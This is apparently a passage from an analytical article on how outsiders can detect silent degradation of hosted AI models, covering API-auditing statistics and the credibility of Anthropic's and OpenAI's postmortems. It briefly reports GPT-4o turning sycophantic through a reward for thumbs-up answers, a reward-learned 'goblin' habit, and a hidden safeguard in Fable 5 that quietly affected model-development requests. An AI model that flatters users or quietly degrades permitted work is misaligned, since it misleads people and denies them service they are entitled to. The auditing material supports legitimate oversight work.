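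But the tracker's tests may be too easy to reveal a modest loss of quality. Opus 5 scores 94 out of 100, give or take 2.3, and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, scores 92. If Opus 5 fell to that level, the drop would still be within the margin of error for a single day. The tracker also reaches Claude through the public API, so it would miss any change to Claude Code.

### Testing whether an API serves the same model

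Researchers have developed more sensitive tests that look for any change in a model's output, whether or not the answers get worse. Most of this work concerns companies that host other developers' models and might secretly use a cheaper version. Quantisation, a common way to make a model cheaper, stores its weights with fewer bits.

#### Comparing answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether two sources' answers to the same prompts could have come from the same distribution. An auditor can compare an API's answers with those from a copy of the model's published weights, or with the same API's earlier answers. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so only the second comparison is possible for Claude, and the auditor must have collected answers before the fault began.

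The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the old source, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the new one, and *k* is this count, the distance between the sources is

average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Suppose that two answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average. If nothing has changed, an old answer and a new one will also agree at 12 on average, and the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree at only 10, the distance is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. To check whether chance could produce a distance of 4, the auditor pools the old and new answers, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the distance each time.

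The test detected quantisation and watermarking (hidden statistical patterns in the text) with a median power of 77.4%, using 25 prompts and ten answers to each. Gao and colleagues then spent less than $1 per service testing 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

A fault that affects only some requests is much harder to find. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a quantised model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the quantised model, the test flagged a difference only about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. The routing bug affected less than 20% of requests even at its peak. The misrouted answers may have differed more from normal ones than a quantised model's do, but when the bug affected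 0.8% of requests, as it did initially, a sample of 250 would contain only about two misrouted answers.

#### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request one token. Because the values fluctuate between identical requests, they average each token's log probability over several requests before a possible change and again over several requests after it. Their test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages, and they judge it with the same shuffling method.

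The researchers tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. The table compares it with two other methods. AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly tests at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
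| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing answers, as Gao and colleagues do | 0.670 | $146 |

The method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints (particular models at particular providers) every hour for over four months and found 37 probable changes. When they asked several providers about these changes, two declined to give details, two didn't reply, and none confirmed a specific change.

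None of these methods work on Claude. Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the providers that returned no log probabilities in March 2025. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Even if Anthropic had provided log probabilities, they might have looked normal during the top-k bug, because the server calculated them before it dropped the most likely token.

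*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can then greatly change how often each token is chosen. If two tokens have equal scores, the server picks each half the time. If an update raises one score by 0.1, that token's share rises to only 52% at a temperature of 1, but to 73% at a temperature of 0.1. The method performed about as well as the best ones that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods. It's the most promising of these for Claude if the API lets the auditor set a low temperature.

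#### Telling a swapped model from a changed setting

Auditors looking for fraud don't want to accuse a provider that has only adjusted a setting, so *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (July 2026) measures how often its audit flags each kind of change. The audit flagged a different model 78% of the time, a small change of temperature 8% of the time, and a switch between minimum and high reasoning effort on the same model 61% of the time. Flagging a change of effort is a drawback in a fraud audit, but it would have been useful to Claude Code users in March. A change from high to medium is smaller, so it would presumably be harder to detect.

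*API-TAIL* (2026) also tries to allow for legitimate differences, such as a provider's choice of temperature or system prompt. But its auditor needs a copy of the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses summaries of a model's reasoning, which are closer to what Claude's users can see. Claude Code stopped showing these summaries by default in March 2026, so its users would have had to turn them back on first.

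A service can pass a test and still have problems. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test by Gao and colleagues on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that it covers only the prompts in the sample. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5, for example, affected requests about developing language models, so prompts on other subjects would not have revealed it. It was also there from the day of release, so there were no earlier answers to compare with.

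Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that can prove which software and weights are running. In their test with a small Llama model, using one reduced total output by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once. Such an environment would stop a provider from secretly swapping models, but it wouldn't have prevented the 2025 bugs, because the chip would have confirmed that the server was running Anthropic's software, including the faulty code.

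### Which of the six faults outsiders could have caught

Tests of the API can't detect a change to Claude Code, however sensitive they are. These tests send the API the same input on different days to see whether the probabilities of its answers have changed. In Claude Code, the harness builds the full input by combining the user's request with the system prompt, the history and the settings. All three changes in 2026 altered how the harness builds this input. An auditor who sent their own input to the API would have correctly found no difference, since Anthropic says the API was unaffected.

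The table gives a rough judgement of what each approach could have found, assuming that somebody had been running it before the fault began.

| Fault | 50 benchmark tasks a day in Claude Code | Comparing the API's answers | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | unlikely | unlikely at 0.8%, possible near the peak | none |
| Corrupted output | unlikely | only if common | search English answers for foreign characters |
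| Top-k bug | no, it mainly affected Haiku 3.5 | possible | repeat prompts with one obvious next word |
| Medium effort | in token use, probably not in the pass rate | no | read the effort setting in the request |
| Caching bug | no | no | compare requests before and after an idle hour |
| Length limits | unlikely in four days | no | read the system prompt in the request |

An outsider could search for the corrupted output with little effort, but might need many answers to find it. If one answer in 1,000 contained a stray character, an outsider would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

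Users could have detected the three harness changes directly, without statistics, because Claude Code sends its requests from the user's own computer. Someone who recorded those requests and compared them after each update could have seen the lower effort setting and the new word limits on the first day. If they had happened to resume an idle session, they could also have seen the instruction to clear old thinking repeated on every turn. They would still have needed a benchmark to tell whether the changes made Claude's work worse. But they would have known which change to test and when it began, and could have run the old and new versions on the same tasks instead of waiting months for a daily average to change.

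## When a provider's explanation deserves belief

An outsider who reads Claude Code's requests can see that a setting has changed, but not why Anthropic changed it. Users also cannot identify a faulty compiler in a data centre from their own computers. For both, they depend on Anthropic's account. OpenAI has published several comparable accounts, and a later discovery makes it possible to check one of them.

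### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, April 27, and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published on April 29, 2025, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to "short-term feedback" but gives few details. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and was delighted with the longer post that followed on May 2.

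OpenAI explained in that longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that it had combined several changes to the model's training that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI had no eval for sycophancy before release, its other evals looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. But some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and wrote in the post that "this was the wrong call".

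OpenAI could have blamed the missing eval and left out the testers' doubts, which outsiders could not have known about. It also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected a subtle effect, and promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models in future.

### The Codex fault that OpenAI missed

In autumn 2025, users increasingly complained that Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, had got worse. OpenAI saw no sign of this in its own use or its main product metrics, but assigned a team to investigate full-time for a week. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (October 31, 2025), OpenAI reported that it had found no "conclusive large issue" behind a steady decline.

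OpenAI had found several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. Codex also became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation repeatedly. A bug in the sampling code made some answers switch language in the middle of a sentence, much like the Thai characters in Claude's answers two months earlier. OpenAI estimated that this bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions, but the share of users affected could be higher. If the bug struck sessions independently, someone with 100 sessions had up to a 22% chance of seeing it.

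OpenAI also listed possible causes it had ruled out, including web search, two months of prompt changes, and two stray newline characters in the requests. It had run evals on every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onward and found no regression.

*Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by Fitch, an outside developer, describes a fault that this search missed. Fitch traced it to version 0.43.0, released on October 1. For security, that version began deleting certain environment variables, which tell other programs where to find the libraries they need. When Codex ran a user's numerical code, it could then fall back on a much slower library without reporting an error. One calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026. OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the release, and thanked Fitch in the release notes.

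In a later version of the account, Fitch claims that OpenAI's team investigated "for weeks" and left without finding a root cause. OpenAI says the dedicated team worked from Monday to Friday and found several causes. The fault Fitch describes can't explain complaints from before October, and it slowed down some users' programs without making the model worse. But it might explain why Codex retried tasks with longer and longer time limits, which OpenAI had noticed and attributed to the model's persistence. A program that suddenly runs eleven times slower could cause the same behaviour.

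OpenAI's evals covered the faulty version, so they presumably ran on machines that didn't depend on the deleted variables. Anthropic's tests had a similar gap in March 2026, when none of them included an idle hour. Nothing suggests that OpenAI knew about the fault and hid it.

### Why the models wrote about goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes a habit that its models learned in training. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to an optional personality called Nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward signal for that personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

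Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers. OpenAI would have expected a more even spread if the habit had come from a general internet trend. The company also tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt. It suspects this was partly because developers reused the model's own answers as training data.

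The timing of OpenAI's explanation is less impressive. OpenAI had added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. The explanation came after Wired had reported on the instruction, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. Vaughan's *The Goblin Incident* points out that people could find the instruction because OpenAI publishes Codex's source code and prompts. OpenAI's post also includes a command for running Codex without the instruction.

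### Testing Anthropic's two postmortems

These cases suggest five tests of an explanation. The table gives a rough verdict on each of Anthropic's postmortems.

| Test | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company admit something costly? | partly | yes, about medium effort |
| Can others check the details? | mainly for the top-k bug | yes for the changes, no for the measured harm |
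| Do the causes fit the dates and symptoms? | mostly | partly |
| Did it state how many users were affected? | for the routing bug only | no |
| Does the account fit what came out later? | yes, so far | yes for the three causes, so far |

An admission is most convincing when it supports the accusation a company wants to rebut. Many users suspected Anthropic of cutting quality to save money. A bug is embarrassing but less damaging, so a dishonest company might be happy to blame one. Anthropic's admissions in September 2025, such as that its evals were weak, are therefore little evidence of its motive. In April 2026, however, Anthropic conceded part of the accusation by admitting it knew that medium effort would reduce quality somewhat. Outsiders could not have discovered that it knew, just as they could not have discovered the doubts of OpenAI's testers.

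However, Anthropic's stated reason for that change shifted. Fortune reported in mid-April that Boris Cherny had attributed it to users' complaints that Claude consumed too many tokens. In the postmortem, Anthropic gave long waits as the main reason and token use as a secondary one. Both may be true, but readers can't tell which mattered more when Anthropic made the decision.

A provider that invents an explanation risks being caught if others can check the details. Engineers at Google received a program that reproduced the top-k fault, so they could have exposed an invented fault. In April, Anthropic published version numbers, the exact wording of the length limits, and the API setting that cleared old thinking, which anyone with an old copy of Claude Code could look for. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the 3% drop or the routing percentages from 2025.

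The April account is weakest on dates and symptoms. The date it gives for the return to high effort is too early for Pro and Max subscribers, and it leaves out adaptive thinking, which Cherny had linked to several fabricated answers. It would have been useful for Anthropic to list the possible causes it had ruled out, as OpenAI did for Codex. If Anthropic had found adaptive thinking harmless, it could have said so in one sentence. Without that list, users can't tell whether the company ruled out adaptive thinking, is still investigating it, or chose not to mention it.

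It is also hard to see why the April postmortem omits the number of people affected. Cherny could look up the effort level of individual sessions, and every request affected by the caching bug carried an instruction to keep only one thinking block, so Anthropic could presumably have counted the affected sessions and requests. In 2025 it gave figures for the routing bug but not for the top-k bug, an omission that the user deepdarkforest called "sneaky" in the Hacker News thread on *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*.

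No later discovery seems to have contradicted the causes given in either postmortem. The Fable 5 safeguard of June 2026 weakened Anthropic's general denial of intentional degradation, but it has no bearing on whether the caching bug existed. Some caution is still sensible because Fitch found the Codex fault ten weeks after OpenAI published its conclusions.

### Honest and still wrong

Whether to believe a provider depends partly on its honesty and partly on its ability to find its own faults. When Anthropic denies lowering quality to cope with demand, believing it mostly requires trusting its honesty, because a company should know what it has decided. Believing its September 2025 statement that users' problems were due to "infrastructure bugs alone" also requires trusting that its engineers missed no other cause.

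Suppose there is a 50% chance that a product has a hidden fault, and that the provider's engineers would find such a fault 60% of the time. If they search and honestly report that they found nothing, the probability of a fault is still

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

If they would find it 90% of the time, the figure is 9%. An honest report of finding nothing is therefore stronger evidence when the search was more likely to find a problem. OpenAI's wording in October 2025 suited this uncertainty. It wrote that it had not found a large problem, which is a weaker claim than saying none existed.

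Anthropic's tests missed faults for weeks in both episodes, so its descriptions of the faults it eventually found deserve more confidence than any suggestion that there were no others. The same caution applies to its April statement that the API was unaffected, because Anthropic hasn't described how it checked.

Mistaken reassurance can also look like dishonesty. According to Nolan, Anthropic initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The employees who wrote those replies may have believed them, since the company had not yet traced the caching bug. But users who knew their sessions were failing had good reason to feel deceived. Saying "We haven't found a cause yet" would have been accurate and caused less resentment.

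### What would make explanations easier to trust

A changelog is the easiest remedy, and Anthropic already has one. A good entry for the medium default would have included both the time saved and the quality lost. Anthropic could also list every change to the system prompt, which anyone can do for Codex by comparing its published versions. That list would have revealed the length limits on April 16, but not the caching bug, because Anthropic couldn't announce a fault it didn't know about.

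Pinning the model version would not have helped in either episode, since the weights never changed. Pinning the Claude Code version would have protected users from the caching bug and probably from the length limits, but not from the 2025 server bugs. However, someone who pinned Codex at 0.43.0 to avoid surprises would have kept Fitch's fault and missed later security fixes.

Anthropic could also publish the results of the continuous production evals it promised in September 2025. It can do far more runs than an outside tracker. OpenAI went further in its Codex investigation and compared hourly user retention with the hardware, software version and time of day. This supported its finding about the older hardware. Published scores would be more convincing if outsiders chose the tasks, because a company can tune its product to a test it has designed.

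Independent trackers that run on an ordinary subscription need Anthropic's permission, because its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit automated access unless the user has an API key or Anthropic has explicitly allowed it. Anthropic could remove any doubt with a sentence that permits quality testing.

Only an outside audit is likely to settle questions of intention. An auditor with access to design documents and usage records could find out whether the medium default had a target for saving computing power, and what happened to the investigation of adaptive thinking. The auditor could protect trade secrets by publishing only the conclusions. An audit would be less useful for finding unknown bugs, because an auditor who reviews the company's existing tests may miss the same cases those tests miss.

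### Credits, refunds and the terms of service

In September 2025 the Hacker News user flutas complained that Anthropic had offered no credits for the degraded service. The user was paying $200 for a subscription that at times felt less useful than ChatGPT's $20 plan.

Anthropic did more in April 2026, when it reset usage limits for all subscribers, but the reset's value was modest. The faults had lasted 47 days by the postmortem's dates, during which a Pro subscriber paid about $31. A reset could restore at most a week's allowance, worth about $4.60, or 15% of what the subscriber had paid. Subscribers who had used up their week's allowance gained the most, those whose week had just begun gained almost nothing, and people who had already left got nothing. Customers who paid by the token had no allowance to reset, so they got nothing either, even if the caching bug had increased their bills.

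Anthropic's consumer terms, in force since October 8, 2025, give subscribers little to rely on. They offer the service "as is", without any warranty of accuracy or reliability. Anthropic may change the service at any time without notice, and payments are non-refundable except where the terms or the law provide otherwise. The terms limit Anthropic's total liability to $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, which comes to $120 for someone on a $20 monthly plan. A separate document, the *Commercial Terms of Service*, covers API customers.

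These conditions are normal for the industry. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as of November 2025. None gave any assurance about quality, even to paying customers, and all six allowed the provider to change the service without notice. They argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, though they report no court ruling on the question.

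American courts may decide some of these questions. *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (Drecksler, 2026) describes a still-unproven complaint that Isabelo Pascual filed in California. The complaint covers people who subscribed directly between March 4 and May 6, 2026, and alleges that Anthropic charged them full price for a degraded service and gave no refunds. It also concerns the tighter peak-hour limits, which Anthropic dropped on May 6 when it raised its limits.

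A separate case, over how Anthropic advertised the usage included in its most expensive plans, has got further. Anthropic argued in September that it had never promised fixed rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. Justia's *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC* records that on November 6 a magistrate judge dismissed part of the case but let the rest go ahead. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* quotes the judge calling the advertising "plausibly misleading". That is enough for the case to continue, but it is not a finding that Anthropic misled anyone. The case also concerns how much people could use Claude, not how well it worked.

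### Did users leave?

Several users told the press or posted online that they had cancelled, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many did. When Nolan reported on the backlash in April 2026, the company had disclosed that it had more than 300,000 business customers but had not published subscriber or active-user figures. The internet traffic firm Similarweb estimated that the Claude app had 20 million monthly users at the end of February and reported rapid growth in March. That estimate is for the app, but the April postmortem was mainly about Claude Code.

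Anthropic's annualised revenue had also more than tripled since the end of 2025. This makes a mass departure unlikely, but many experienced programmers could have left while even more new customers arrived. OpenAI announced 4 million active Codex users on the day of the postmortem, without saying how many had come from Claude Code. To measure the effect on loyalty, Anthropic would have to publish cancellation rates for people who used Claude Code before March, ideally comparing those who encountered the caching bug with those who didn't.
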